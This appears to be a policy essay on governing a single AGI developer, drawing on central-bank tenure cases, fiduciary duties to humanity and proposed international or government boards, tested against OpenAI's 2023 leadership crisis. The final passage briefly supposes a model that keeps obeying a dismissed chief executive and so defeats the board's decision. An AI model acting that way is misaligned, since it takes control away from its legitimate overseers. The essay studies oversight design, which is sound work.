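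In August 2005 the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee voted five to four to cut interest rates, with the governor, Mervyn King, in the minority. King stayed until 2013 and lost several more votes. The bank regularly published how each member had voted, so people were used to disagreement and did not take a defeat as a sign that the governor had lost control. An AGI developer's board could make disagreement similarly routine by voting regularly on smaller matters, such as the conditions for a test. A chief executive who had already lost many of these votes would find it harder to treat another loss as a reason to resign.

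### Latvia's suspended governor

In February 2018 Latvia's anti-corruption office detained Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, the country's central bank governor, on suspicion of bribery. It then barred him from his duties, which left Latvia without a vote at the ECB's policy meetings. He and the ECB both challenged the ban. Challenges to a national measure must normally start in a national court, but central bank governors can go straight to the EU's top court, as Smits explains in *A National Measure Annulled by the European Court of Justice*.

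The Court of Justice of the European Union annulled Latvia's temporary ban on its central bank governor on 26 February 2019. According to its *The Court annuls the decision suspending the Governor of the Central Bank* (2019), even a temporary ban counts as removal, because otherwise a government could get rid of a governor by calling the dismissal a suspension. A country may suspend a governor to protect an investigation, but must show "sufficient indications" of serious misconduct. Latvia offered no evidence in its written case. The court's president asked for documents at the hearing, but the ones Latvia then sent did not support the accusations either.

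In December 2023 a Latvian court convicted Rimšēvičs of bribery and sentenced him to six years in prison, though he could still appeal, according to The Baltic Times' *First instance court slaps real jail term on former central bank president* (2023). The EU court had never ruled on his guilt, and Latvia could have kept him suspended by producing evidence, so the conviction does not make the EU court wrong. The EU ruling's weakness was that it came too late. Rimšēvičs had already been out of office for a year, and Bloomberg (2019) reported that his term was due to end in December 2019. A government that wanted to swing one particular vote could have done so before losing the case.

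### Slaughter, Cook and the president's power to dismiss

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, writing that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance, and he accused them of none of these. The Supreme Court had upheld that limit on removing the commission's members in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor*.

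The court overruled that precedent in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, who must be able to dismiss anyone who uses it on his behalf, so that voters know whom to blame. Roberts also argued that cutting an agency off from the president does not free it from politics and often makes it more subservient to Congress.

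The case that preserved the Fed's protection began in August 2025, when the head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency publicly accused Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, of committing mortgage fraud in 2021, before she joined the Fed. Less than half an hour later, Trump posted that she "must resign, now!!!" Within a week he tried to dismiss her, the first such attempt in the Fed's 111 years. Cook denies the charge and argues that Trump wants to force the Fed to lower interest rates.

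In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the justices left her in office by five votes to four, and Roberts again wrote for the majority. The decision settled several points:

- Courts can review whether a president has cause to remove a governor.
- The threshold for cause is "substantial". It depends on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties.
- Before dismissing a governor, the president must explain the evidence and give a deadline and a way to respond, though a written exchange is enough. A social media post does not count.
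- A court can keep a governor in office while the case continues.
- The Fed's for-cause protection is constitutional.

The court did not decide whether the mortgage allegations, if true, would be cause for dismissal.

Roberts justified the exception by comparing the Fed with the First and Second Banks of the United States, founded in 1791 and 1816, which presidents did not control. Justice Thomas objected in dissent that those banks regulated nobody, while the Fed's governors regulate much of the economy. Justice Barrett saw a "serious tension" with *Slaughter*, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). They have a point. If the FTC's members must answer to the president because they can write rules and punish companies, it is not obvious why the Fed's bank regulators should be exempt. Only Roberts and Justice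 Kavanaugh joined both majorities, so the exception depends on few votes.

Other federal boards have little protection left against presidential dismissal. The Congressional Research Service describes the Federal Reserve as the only exception so far to the rule that presidents can dismiss senior executive officials at will. In deciding whether to allow other exceptions, the Supreme Court may look for precedents from the country's founding, and a commission in charge of AGI would struggle to find one.

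Congress can still require a minimum number of members, or more than a simple majority, before a commission acts, as the Congressional Research Service points out in its analysis of *Slaughter*. Suppose an AGI commission had seven members and needed five votes to approve a dangerous training run. If the law did not allow temporary replacements, a president who dismissed three opponents would have four members left and could not get approval until the Senate confirmed a fifth. Such a rule would preserve the commission's power to block a run, but it would not help members who wanted to act against the president's wishes.

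The court said Trump could try again to dismiss Cook with proper notice, and in October 2026 he set up a committee to investigate her (PBS News, *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook*, 2026). Its members are his chief economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, and two other officials he chose. Cook refused to appear, and her lawyer called the committee "a façade designed to obscure a predetermined decision" (ABC News, *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing*, 2026). The White House has set the hearing for 14 December (Talking Points Memo, *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’*, 2026). If Trump dismisses her again, the courts will probably have to decide what counts as cause.

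Whatever the outcome of her case, Lisa Cook has kept her vote on the Federal Reserve Board for more than 15 months while contesting her removal. Rebecca Slaughter of the Federal Trade Commission lost her seat during her case, because the Supreme Court blocked the order that had reinstated her. Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, the governor of Latvia's central bank, was out for a year before he won. For a director trying to stop something dangerous, staying in office during the lawsuit may matter more than winning it. An AGI developer's charter could provide that no removal takes effect until a court has reviewed it, and set a deadline of a few weeks for that review so that a director who really had taken bribes could not stay for years.

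### Would the model suit an AGI developer?

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, asks in *Unelected Power* (2018) when a democracy should hand decisions to officials whom voters cannot remove. The table applies simplified versions of his main conditions to interest rates, bank supervision and the board of a single AGI developer.

| Condition | Interest rates | Bank supervision | AGI developer's board |
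|---|---|---|---|
| Lawmakers can set a goal that outsiders can check | Yes, 2% inflation | Partly, through capital rules and stress tests | Not for "safe" or "good for humanity" |
| Society broadly agrees on the goal | Yes | Mostly | On avoiding catastrophe, but not on how fast to build AGI or who should benefit |
| Politicians would struggle to keep their own promises | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The tools are limited and likely to work, and outside experts can judge them | Mostly | Mostly | Few proven tools, and outsiders may lack access |
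| Officials do not make major choices about values or who gets what | Mostly | Mostly | No |
| Legislators can oversee the results | Yes | Harder, because much is confidential | Only with technical staff of their own |

An AGI board best meets the condition about promises. Leaders may sincerely promise to pause if a model looks dangerous, then find reasons to continue when the model is nearly finished and worth a fortune. They would then be much like the government in Barro and Gordon's model, which is a good argument for having someone else decide.

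The board does worst on the conditions about goals and values. The public knows that a central bank has missed its target if inflation is 6%, but it cannot tell whether an AGI developer has avoided disaster because its board was careful or because it was lucky. Economists also have decades of data on how interest rates affect prices. A central bank that raises rates too far can cut them at the next meeting. This won't undo the harm to people who lost their jobs in the meantime, but it can limit the damage, whereas a board that wrongly approved a dangerous model might have no chance to correct its mistake.

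Governments also delegate bank supervision, although nobody can measure a bank's safety directly. Supervisors keep their authority even after serious mistakes. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, and the Fed's own review found that they had not acted forcefully enough. Yet few people concluded that politicians should supervise banks themselves. Lawmakers and regulators have made the vague aim of safety easier to check by setting capital requirements and testing whether banks could survive a hypothetical recession.

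This reply works for part of an AGI board's job. A legislature could bar the developer from using a model until outside testers have tried and failed to make it help with a biological attack, and anyone with access to the results could see whether the board had enforced the rule. But bank supervisors learned what to measure from hundreds of failed banks, most of which did limited harm. The board of a single AGI developer would have no other developers to compare with its own, and could not wait for failures to show that its tests were wrong. Unlike bank supervisors, it would also be running the organization it judges.

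Congress could not safely solve the problem of tenure by giving the job to the Fed. In *Cook*, the Supreme Court upheld the Fed with its existing enforcement powers, but declined to suggest that Congress could add regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". The law firm Jones Day (2026) considers it unsettled how much executive power the Fed can hold while its governors keep their protection from removal.

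Long terms and a separate budget would still help protect an AGI board from pressure by managers, even if no one can measure the directors' success. But strong protection makes bad directors harder to remove, so it suits narrow tasks better than broad ones. Elected governments could decide whether to build AGI and how to share its benefits, and leave the board to decide whether each model had passed the agreed tests. The directors would still have to use their judgment when a model passed every test but its engineers were worried. In those cases, the board could be allowed to order a pause of, say, 90 days, after which elected leaders would have to extend it or publicly accept the risk.

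## Duties to humanity or to member states

Directors who are hard to dismiss need to know whose interests to protect. An AGI developer's charter could give them a duty to humanity or to the states that set up the project. Such a duty would have little effect without a purpose the directors must serve, a beneficiary who can complain, and a court that can order a remedy.

A pension fund's trustees must invest its money to provide pensions. If they lend it to a friend on easy terms, a retired worker can complain, and a judge can make the trustees repay the loss.

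A charter can easily name humanity as its purpose, but nobody represents all of the world's roughly eight billion people. The board might spend most of its time in court if anyone could sue to enforce its duty to humanity, while directors would risk little by ignoring that duty if nobody could.

### Who can complain under existing forms

Only stockholders with 2% of a Delaware PBC's shares, or $2 million worth in a listed company if that is less, can sue over how its directors balance profit against the public's interests. The Delaware Code also limits what they can win. Unless a director has a conflict of interest, striking the balance badly does not normally count as disloyalty or bad faith, so a charter can exempt the director from paying damages for it. Owning the company's stock is not by itself a conflict.

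Founders can tighten some of these rules with a charter that treats a failure to balance the interests as disloyalty and requires public reports and certification by an outside body. Otherwise, the company only has to report to its stockholders, once every two years. But the code has no provision that lets the public sue. An article in Lawfare, an online legal journal, warns that the managers of a benefit corporation can use the public as a pretext while pursuing profit, and that little in the corporate form would hinder them.

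A charity's directors have a duty to serve its purpose, and state attorneys general are the main enforcers of that duty. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the Foundation's directors owe duties to the Foundation, its mission and its "public beneficiaries". Delaware's attorney general takes those beneficiaries to be all of humanity. But the California agreement also describes the Foundation's assets in the state as benefiting "the People of California", who make up about 0.5% of humanity. Only Californians elect the state's attorney general, who may therefore have a reason to favor them if their interests conflict with those of humanity as a whole.

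Anthropic's trust has a purpose but no particular beneficiaries, which Delaware law allows. The trustees were supposed to protect humanity's long-term interests, partly against pressure for profit. Yet the power to enforce the trust in court lay with the company and with groups of stockholders who had held enough shares for long enough, as the trust's designers explained on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance in 2023.

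### OpenAI's mission-only clause

Directors of a public benefit corporation must normally balance several interests. The certificate of incorporation of OpenAI's public benefit corporation instead gives directors a single aim on safety and security, as the attorneys general required in 2025. Under the wording agreed with the California Attorney General, they must "consider only the Mission", which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and may not weigh stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest".

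Fried and Reiter read the clause as requiring directors to ignore investors on these matters. It also seems to exclude other considerations, such as employees' hopes of selling their shares or a large customer's preferred launch date. Read literally, it even excludes the separate interests of people whom a release would harm, which PBC directors normally have to weigh. Those people would count only as members of humanity, so directors could decide that other people's gains outweighed their losses.

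The clause covers every decision that members of the Safety and Security Committee make in that role, but OpenAI has not explained what else counts as "safety and security". Not For Private Gain criticizes the clause for not explicitly covering lobbying. The directors might therefore have to ignore profit when deciding whether to run a safety test, but be free to consider it when deciding whether to lobby against a law requiring the test.

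The certificate also does not define what benefits humanity. A director could argue that revenue from an early release would pay for the computers OpenAI needs to stay ahead of less careful companies. Profit would then matter again, as a means to the mission. A director of a single AGI developer could not cite rivals, but could still argue that the revenue would pay for medical research.

In a separate document, the OpenAI Charter, OpenAI has also promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, and to help it instead. That promise could matter a great deal if governments wanted to merge the leading developers into one. The company must use the Charter's principles in pursuing its mission, but Not For Private Gain points out that the promise is missing from the certificate and so does not legally bind it.

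An attorney general could act against the Foundation's directors if their committee approved the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. Those reasons would be hard to prove, because few directors would record them in the minutes. Not For Private Gain proposes that the attorneys general require a written record, made at the time, of how the committee reached each important decision.

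### Public power as a trust for humanity

Some legal scholars think governments already owe duties to humanity. Fox-Decent and Criddle (2018), in *The Internal Morality of International Law*, start from the principle that nobody may dictate terms to an equal. People need a state to settle their disputes, but the state can then dominate them. Fox-Decent and Criddle conclude that international law gives states power only on condition that they use it on behalf of everyone subject to it.

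This leads them to test any public act by asking whether the authorities could intelligibly claim to be acting on behalf of the people it affects. A government can make that claim to a tobacco company about health warnings on cigarette packets, even if the company dislikes them, but it cannot make it to a torture victim about the torture. The test also requires officials to resist corruption, treat like cases alike and give due regard to everyone's legitimate interests.

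The duty extends to some foreigners. States divide the earth's surface among themselves, so a refugee whom every state turned away would be trespassing everywhere. Fox-Decent and Criddle argue that states can justify their control of territory to such a person only if they help protect refugees.

*Fiduciaries of Humanity*, by Criddle and Fox-Decent, applies the theory to international institutions too, so it would cover an AGI project founded by treaty. The theory is harder to apply to a private developer because, in their account, a fiduciary holds "entrusted power" over someone else's interests. A law that gave one company the sole right to build AGI could count as entrusting it with power, but nobody would have entrusted power to a company that had merely got ahead of its rivals.

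Eyal Benvenisti of Tel Aviv University reached a similar view through different reasoning. In *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2011), he argued that governments should consider how their policies affect foreigners even if no treaty requires it. The International Court of Justice used the phrase "trustees of humanity" when discussing fairness between generations in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. In *Trustees of Humanity* (2026), Benvenisti sees this as support for his theory, though advisory opinions do not bind states.

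In *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (Opinio Juris, 2013), Benvenisti also acknowledges that governments have often invoked humanity to excuse colonial rule and other interference abroad. He wants to use the idea to give foreigners a voice in decisions that affect them. An AGI project that claimed to act for humanity without hearing from outsiders would deserve the same suspicion as those governments.

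Davis (2018), in *The Private Law State*, doubts that ideas from private law can settle such questions. Davis argues that detailed rules written for trustees and company directors fit governments badly, while broad principles such as loyalty fit better but give less guidance. Fox-Decent and Criddle reply that they never expected to decide cases from the idea of a fiduciary alone, and that they rely heavily on principles against domination and against using people as mere means.

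Those principles would be clear enough for an AGI board to apply in extreme cases. For example, directors could not claim to act on behalf of a minority while helping a government to enslave it. But the principles would be much less useful for deciding whether a cure for cancer was worth a 1% risk of disaster.

### Does a duty to everyone free directors from answering to anyone?

Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita have made the best-known case against asking company leaders to look after the wider public. *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (Bebchuk and Tallarita, 2021) calls the approach inadequate and largely counterproductive. It argues that leaders would have more discretion but no good reason to use it for outsiders, and that lawmakers might put off regulation that would do outsiders more good. In a newspaper article that year, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021) added that executives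 cite the interests of workers and customers when they want investors to leave them alone.

Many American states let directors consider workers and communities when selling a company. Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita examined more than 100 sales to private equity firms under such laws. The companies' leaders bargained for stockholders and for themselves, but generally got little or nothing for anyone else.

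The problem would be worse with humanity as the beneficiary, because almost any decision helps some part of it. A chief executive could defend a fast release as helping the sick, or a slow one as protecting future generations. In an article about Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Tallarita wrote that a company's planners find it very hard to make an enforceable commitment to a social purpose. He warned governments not to rely on AI companies to regulate themselves.

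The objection is strong against a vague duty, but it does not show that directors should answer to stockholders instead, since stockholders may profit from risks that others bear. *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* favours outside regulation for this reason. Such regulation would work for a private developer in a country with a capable government, but less well for a project run by governments, because the member states would be regulating themselves and people elsewhere would have no regulator.

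A narrower duty could, for example, forbid directors to release a model before outside testers have finished the agreed tests. But nobody can list every danger in advance, so the board would still need a general duty to cover the rest.

A charter could also provide for an advocate to bring complaints on humanity's behalf. States outside the project might jointly choose the advocate, who would have the right to read safety reports and go to court. This would avoid giving every person the right to sue, but the advocate would need their own technical staff and a budget that the project could not cut.

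Finally, the law can regulate how directors decide. According to *Keeping the Promise of Public Fiduciary Theory* (Criddle and Fox-Decent, 2016), a fiduciary's duty of care includes defining the problem, finding the permissible options, weighing each one and giving an objectively reasonable explanation for the choice. Ethan Leib and Stephen Galoob believe that a fiduciary must also act from the right motives. Criddle and Fox-Decent reply that motive is legally irrelevant, whether it is loyalty, fear of a lawsuit or a wish to get into heaven.

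If they are right, a court could ask whether a director had read the test results, considered a delay and answered the main objections, without having to find out whether she truly cared about humanity. Clever directors could still write convincing reasons for a bad decision, but this would be harder if the advocate's written objections were in the same file.

### Delegates and loyal directors at the World Bank

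A duty to member states has more obvious beneficiaries than a duty to humanity. A charter must still specify whether directors are delegates, who vote as their governments instruct, or owe loyalty to the organisation as a whole.

The World Bank uses both models. Under its founding articles, its president, officers and staff owe their duty "entirely to the Bank and to no other authority", and governments may not try to influence them. This rule does not cover the Bank's 25 executive directors. The largest shareholders each appoint their own director, and most other countries form groups that each elect one. The directors work full-time at the Bank, which pays them and expects them to look after its interests, but they also represent the countries that chose them.

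The United States openly instructs its executive director at the World Bank. Since 1977, Congress has required the Treasury to have the director oppose most loans to governments that grossly violate human rights. A 1989 law bars the director from voting for a project with significant environmental effects unless the board has had an environmental assessment of it for at least 120 days. The treaty governing the European Central Bank, by contrast, forbids the bank's decision-makers to take instructions from anyone.

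Delegates may be better placed than independent directors to overrule a determined leader, because their governments back them. In 2007 a group of the World Bank's executive directors found that its president, Paul Wolfowitz, had broken its rules in arranging a pay rise for his companion, who worked there. Many staff and several European governments wanted him to go. The US government defended him until shortly before he agreed to resign in May. OpenAI's directors faced hostile funders and staff in 2023, whereas many of the Bank's funders and staff supported its directors.

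A delegate cannot easily put the organisation first when their government objects, and people harmed by a project may have no delegate who will speak for them. The World Bank created an Inspection Panel in 1993, after protests over a dam it was financing in India. Two or more people affected by a project can complain to the panel that the Bank has broken its own policies. The panel can investigate if the Bank's executive directors agree, but it cannot stop the project or order compensation.

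Outsiders may also be unable to sue the project, because international organisations often have legal immunity. Villagers in India sued the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank Group's arm for lending to private companies, over pollution from a coal plant it had financed. In 2019 the US Supreme Court held that the corporation did not have absolute immunity. The villagers still lost, because lower courts found that the case was essentially about conduct in India. A treaty for an AGI project would need to name a court and waive the project's immunity there. Otherwise, outsiders could have nowhere to sue even if the project owed them a duty.

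### A release that benefits the members

Suppose an AGI project's member states have two billion people and the rest of the world has six billion. The board can release a model now or test it for another year. More testing would reduce the chance of an accident but delay the benefits. An accident would cost the world $40 trillion, spread evenly over everyone. These figures are invented, and money is a crude measure of a disaster that would also kill people.

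| | Release now | Test for a year first |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to members | $300 billion | $200 billion |
| Benefit to non-members | $30 billion | $20 billion |
| Chance of the accident | 1% | 0.2% |
| Expected loss to members | $100 billion | $20 billion |
| Expected loss to non-members | $300 billion | $60 billion |
| **Net result for members** | **+$200 billion** | **+$180 billion** |
| **Net result for non-members** | **−$270 billion** | **−$40 billion** |
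| **Net result for the world** | **−$70 billion** | **+$140 billion** |

Members do slightly better if the board releases the model now, while the world as a whole does much better if it waits.

| Directors' duty | Likely decision | Who could challenge it |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a member state's instructions | Release now | That government, by replacing its delegate |
| Loyalty to an organisation that exists to benefit its members | Release now | Member states, if the treaty provides a court |
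| A PBC's balance of interests | Either | Stockholders above the threshold |
| A charity's duty to benefit humanity | Wait | An attorney general, and in some states a fellow director |
| OpenAI's mission-only clause | Wait, if this counts as a safety decision | Attorneys general, through their power over the Foundation |
| Criddle and Fox-Decent's test | Wait, and deal with non-members' remaining loss | Nobody, unless the treaty names someone |
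| No release before the agreed tests are complete | Wait | Whoever the charter names |

Banning instructions to directors would not help non-members here. A director loyal to the organisation would still vote to release the model now, because the organisation exists for its members. The treaty would have to include non-members in the organisation's purpose. Otherwise, non-members could offer the members more than $20 billion to wait and still be much better off, but they would be paying for protection from a risk they had never agreed to take.

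Waiting does not make the decision fair to everyone either, because non-members would still expect to lose $40 billion. A director who only added up humanity's gains and losses would accept this, but it is harder to claim that the release is on the non-members' behalf. The members could pay them $40 billion and keep $140 billion.

The answer also depends on the chance that an immediate release would cause an accident, which nobody can estimate precisely. If the directors put it at 0.4% instead of 1%, they would calculate that the world gains $170 billion from releasing now, more than from waiting. A director who wanted to release the model would only need to find a somewhat more optimistic expert, and a court would be unlikely to call that bad faith. The rule about completing the tests would give the same answer with either estimate.

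## Proposed boards for a single AGI developer, tested on the 2023 crisis

Whatever duty a charter gives directors, carrying it out may one day mean dismissing the person who runs the project. Three published designs for a single AGI developer would give that power to very different people. One copies Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Another is a company whose shares people and governments all over the world could buy. The third is a US government project with a board of technical experts. All three concentrate on other problems, such as sharing power between countries or approving dangerous experiments. The test here is how each would have coped in November 2023, when OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman and took him back within five days.

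### Intelsat and Comsat

In the early 1960s, the United States led the world in communications satellites and could have built a global system alone. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States decided to share the system mainly to win over developing countries during the Cold War. It also wanted to prevent a private monopoly by the telephone company AT&T, which had little commercial reason to serve those countries.

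In 1962 Congress created a company, Comsat, to set up the system with other nations. Telecommunications carriers owned half of its shares and the general public owned the rest. Six of the fifteen directors represented the carriers, six represented the public, and the president appointed three. Michael McManus, a former White House assistant to President Reagan, was one of the presidential directors in the 1980s. In May 1987 Reagan announced that he would nominate McManus for another term (Reagan Library, 1987). The three presidential directors could not control Comsat, but they had reason to stay on good terms with the president.

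Under Intelsat's first agreements, members voted in proportion to their expected use of the satellites, which they estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States began with about 60% of the votes, and its share could not fall below 50.5% however many countries joined. For fourteen kinds of important decision, it also needed the support of other members with 12.5% of the votes. For some of these, including budgets and contracts, that requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5%, so the United States could then pass these decisions without any European support.

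Comsat managed the satellites and also cast the American votes. Nothing could pass without those votes, so the other members could not vote Comsat out as manager. They accepted this partly because Europe could not build a rival system, and partly because the United States had promised to renegotiate.

The new agreements took effect in 1973 and ended American dominance. They capped each member's vote at 40% and moved management from Comsat to Intelsat's own staff by 1979. In a staff newsletter, COMSAT (1986) put its share at about 25%, with Britain next at 12%. The board then had 28 governors, one of whom represented Iran, Pakistan, Korea and Turkey together. The governors rarely took formal votes, and Comsat could not block a decision alone.

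The later agreement, printed in the United Nations Treaty Series (1981), gave the board firm control over Intelsat's chief executive, the director general. The board chose the director general, subject to confirmation by an assembly in which every country had one vote, and could dismiss the director general for cause "on its own authority". If the post fell vacant, the board named a senior officer to fill it, with all the director general's powers. Intelsat had an acting head for at least four months after Dean Burch died in August 1991. The Los Angeles Times' *Nominees for Intelsat Chief Disclosed* (1991) reported that the board was due to consider four candidates that December, including the acting head and the chairman of Comsat.

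A rule that requires cause works best when the misconduct is obvious. Richard Colino, Intelsat's director general in the 1980s, pleaded guilty to defrauding the organization of $5 million, according to Tech Monitor. His former deputy pleaded guilty to conspiracy in the same affair (Los Angeles Times' *Former Executive in Satellite Group Admits Fraud Plan*). Few engineers would threaten to resign over the removal of a chief executive who had stolen from their company. OpenAI's directors accused Altman of a lack of candour, which is much harder to prove and easier for loyal colleagues to excuse.

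### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts Intelsat's structure to AI, but acknowledges that many details of the proposal are surely wrong. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would agree not to train the most advanced models outside the project.

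The United States would own 52% of the project and the other eight founders 15% between them. The plan reserves 10% for all countries that follow the project's rules, whether or not they join, and offers the last 23% to other countries and to companies. Each country with more than 1% of the investment would appoint a governor. Votes would be proportional to ownership, except that companies would have no votes.

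Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States could supply alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). Major decisions include deploying a model and choosing the company that builds it, but not dismissing the project's head. The American governor could therefore dismiss the head, or block the dismissal, whatever the other governors wanted.

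Suppose the project has 14 governors: one from the United States, eight from the other founders and five from later members. The later members have bought the whole 23%, and countries within each group hold equal stakes. The reserved 10% carries no votes, so the United States has 52 of the remaining 90 points, or 57.8%. The governors learn that the head has hidden a failed safety test. Seven of the eight other founders and four of the five later members vote to dismiss the head, while the United States and the remaining two countries vote against.

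| | Forethought's plan | Intelsat's rules from 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American share of the vote | 57.8% | 40%, because of the cap |
| Governors for dismissal | 11 of 14 | 11 of 14 |
| Votes for dismissal | 35% | 50% |
| What dismissal requires | More than half of the votes | Two-thirds of the votes and at least four governors, or all governors but three |
| Result | The head stays | The head goes |

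Support for dismissal rises from 35% to 50% because Intelsat's rules shared any votes above the 40% cap equally among the other governors. That is still short of two-thirds, but 11 of 14 governors is all but three, which was enough under Intelsat's rules regardless of how many votes they had. The same rules would have stopped the United States from dismissing the head on its own, since it would have needed at least five other governors to reach two-thirds.

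The person in dispute might not work for the project, because Forethought wants it to hire a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind to do the development. The governors could not dismiss that company's chief executive, who would direct the engineers, but they could replace the company, which would be a major decision. In the example, the United States could remove an official by itself, but to replace the company it would need another 8 of the 90 points and the agreement of five more founders.

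The United States might also start with far more than 52% of the votes. Until later members join, only the founders' 67 points carry votes, and the United States has 78% of them. If only voting points count, it would keep at least two-thirds until other countries had bought more than 11 of the 23 points for sale, and points bought by companies would not reduce its share. While it holds two-thirds, only the rule requiring six founders to agree would limit American power over major decisions, and the draft treaty in Forethought's appendix omits that rule.

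Forethought gives the United States this much power because it doubts that Washington would join on weaker terms. It relies on physical safeguards to prevent a US takeover. Half of the computing would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If the technology allowed, unlocking the project's models would require the consent of six founders. These safeguards might deter a takeover, but they are too drastic for a dispute over whether the project's head has been honest. Had OpenAI been such a project in 2023, the White House would probably have decided whether Altman stayed.

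### A company open to the world's investors

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a different model in 2025, which he calls open global investment. One or more companies would develop AGI, and people, funds and governments around the world could buy their shares. In the version with a single company, the host government would help it get ahead, for example by limiting rivals' access to advanced chips. No country could own more than a fixed share, perhaps 20%.

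Stockholders would elect the directors, as they do at most companies. Bostrom wants the board to meet more often than usual and to have more resources for oversight, but the model reserves no seats for governments or safety experts. The model's main attraction is that it could start soon, under laws investors already understand. He also argues that the US Constitution protects foreign stockholders' property better than a treaty would, because Congress can override a treaty with a later law. In 1946, Congress cut Britain off from the atomic research the two countries had shared during the war, despite a promise between their governments.

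The board's power over the chief executive would depend on who held the votes. Bostrom gives an example with three classes of shares, carrying 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each, and suggests that founders might hold the 1,000-vote shares. If everyone else's shares had one vote, a founder could outvote them all with just over 0.1% of the company. The directors would then be no freer to dismiss that founder than Meta's are to dismiss Zuckerberg. Bostrom would prefer votes to be widely spread, in which case the directors could dismiss a chief executive who had no special shares.

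But the stockholders could then dismiss the directors. OpenAI's investors got the outcome they wanted in 2023 without that right. If they had held votes, Microsoft and the others could have replaced the board directly. The investors in Bostrom's proposal might behave differently, because AGI could affect their lives as well as their savings, and a government with a 20% stake would have citizens to protect. Still, an investor who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely may prefer the chief executive who has made the shares valuable.

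### A board of experts over a government project

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers how to make a project under direct US government control safer, without taking a position on whether the government should take such control of AGI development. Under the proposal, Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts with legal authority over the project. The closest model for the appointments is the board that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons facilities. It has up to five members, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. No more than three can belong to the same party, and the law requires all of them to be respected experts in nuclear safety.

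Expertise in AI risk is harder to identify. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of some basic ideas about catastrophic risk, so a good record in machine learning would not be enough. Candidates could instead come from independent safety groups such as METR and Redwood Research, or from government offices that test defence technology.

The board would have to approve large new training runs and the use of new models inside the project. Engineers would first have to present evidence that the next step was safe, and the most consequential steps would need more than a simple majority. If the board had five members and approval needed four votes, any two members could block a training run. Junior staff could also halt a run briefly, but longer halts would need approval from more senior people and eventually from the board.

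Hastings-Woodhouse does not give the board the power to appoint or dismiss the project's head. In November 2023 such a board could have refused to approve OpenAI's next model until managers proved what they had told it about safety checks. Altman would have kept his job, so the board would not have needed to replace him and the staff would have had no reason to demand his return. But the board's evidence would have come largely from people who worked for the chief executive it distrusted. An internal audit team, which Hastings-Woodhouse also recommends, could reduce that problem.

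A president who supported the project's head could probably end the deadlock by dismissing experts from the board. If two experts were blocking a run, replacing one of them could be enough. The proposal dates from September 2025, nine months before the Supreme Court's decision in *Slaughter* left most such board members with little protection from dismissal. The plan also lets the president order a halt without the board, so the White House could impose a halt itself and, since *Slaughter*, has a way to end one imposed by the experts.

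### What changes when there is no rival

With only one AGI developer, staff would have no equivalent of Microsoft's 2023 job offer, and this change would help a board most. Resigning in protest costs an engineer who earns $2 million a year almost nothing if a rival would pay the same, but $1.6 million a year if there is no other AGI developer and the next-best job pays $400,000. The directors would then have good reason to doubt that nine in ten of the staff would leave, as they threatened to in 2023.

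The staff could still refuse to work, and the outcome would then depend largely on whether they or the board could hold out longer. A strike normally hurts an employer because customers leave and rivals get ahead, but a single AGI developer might lose little by stopping research for a month. A board concerned about safety might even welcome the pause. But it would still need some people to keep working to secure the models already in use.

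The contrast between WeWork and Meta suggests that outside investors would have the most influence before the developer could fund itself from profits. Forethought estimates that the largest training run could cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and few institutions could replace a funder that withdrew from a project of that size. After AGI arrived, the revenue would help whoever controlled the company's bank accounts, usually its leadership.

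Customers could not take their business elsewhere either. A hospital that relied on the developer's models would want the dispute over quickly and would probably ask the government to end it. That pressure would tend to favour the people who had been running the systems, because reinstating them would look like the fastest way back to normal.

Governments would gain the most leverage, especially the one that hosted the project. It could withhold electricity, chips or security clearances from either side, or change the law. Before Intelsat became a private company in 2001, its board opposed a bill in the US Congress. The board took steps to call an emergency meeting of Intelsat's 143 member countries and to have a tribunal examine the bill, and it told managers to look harder for a home outside the United States (SpaceNews). An AGI project's board would find it hard to threaten such a move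 if half of the project's computers were in the United States, as Forethought proposes. The directors could be very hard to defy if the host government trusted them, but they might be able to do little except object if it preferred the chief executive.

AI could eventually make staff much less able to check either the board or the chief executive by refusing to cooperate. The 70 or so OpenAI employees who did not threaten to leave in 2023 could hardly have run the company, but they might have been enough if models could have done nine-tenths of the work. A board could then survive a mass resignation, but so could a dismissed chief executive who kept access to the models and had a few dozen loyal engineers.

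The models' instructions would matter too. Forethought would make limits on those instructions a major decision, partly so that no model is loyal to a single person or country. If the board dismissed the chief executive, a model that took orders from whoever was legally in charge would help the board, while one that kept helping the former chief executive could make the dismissal ineffective.

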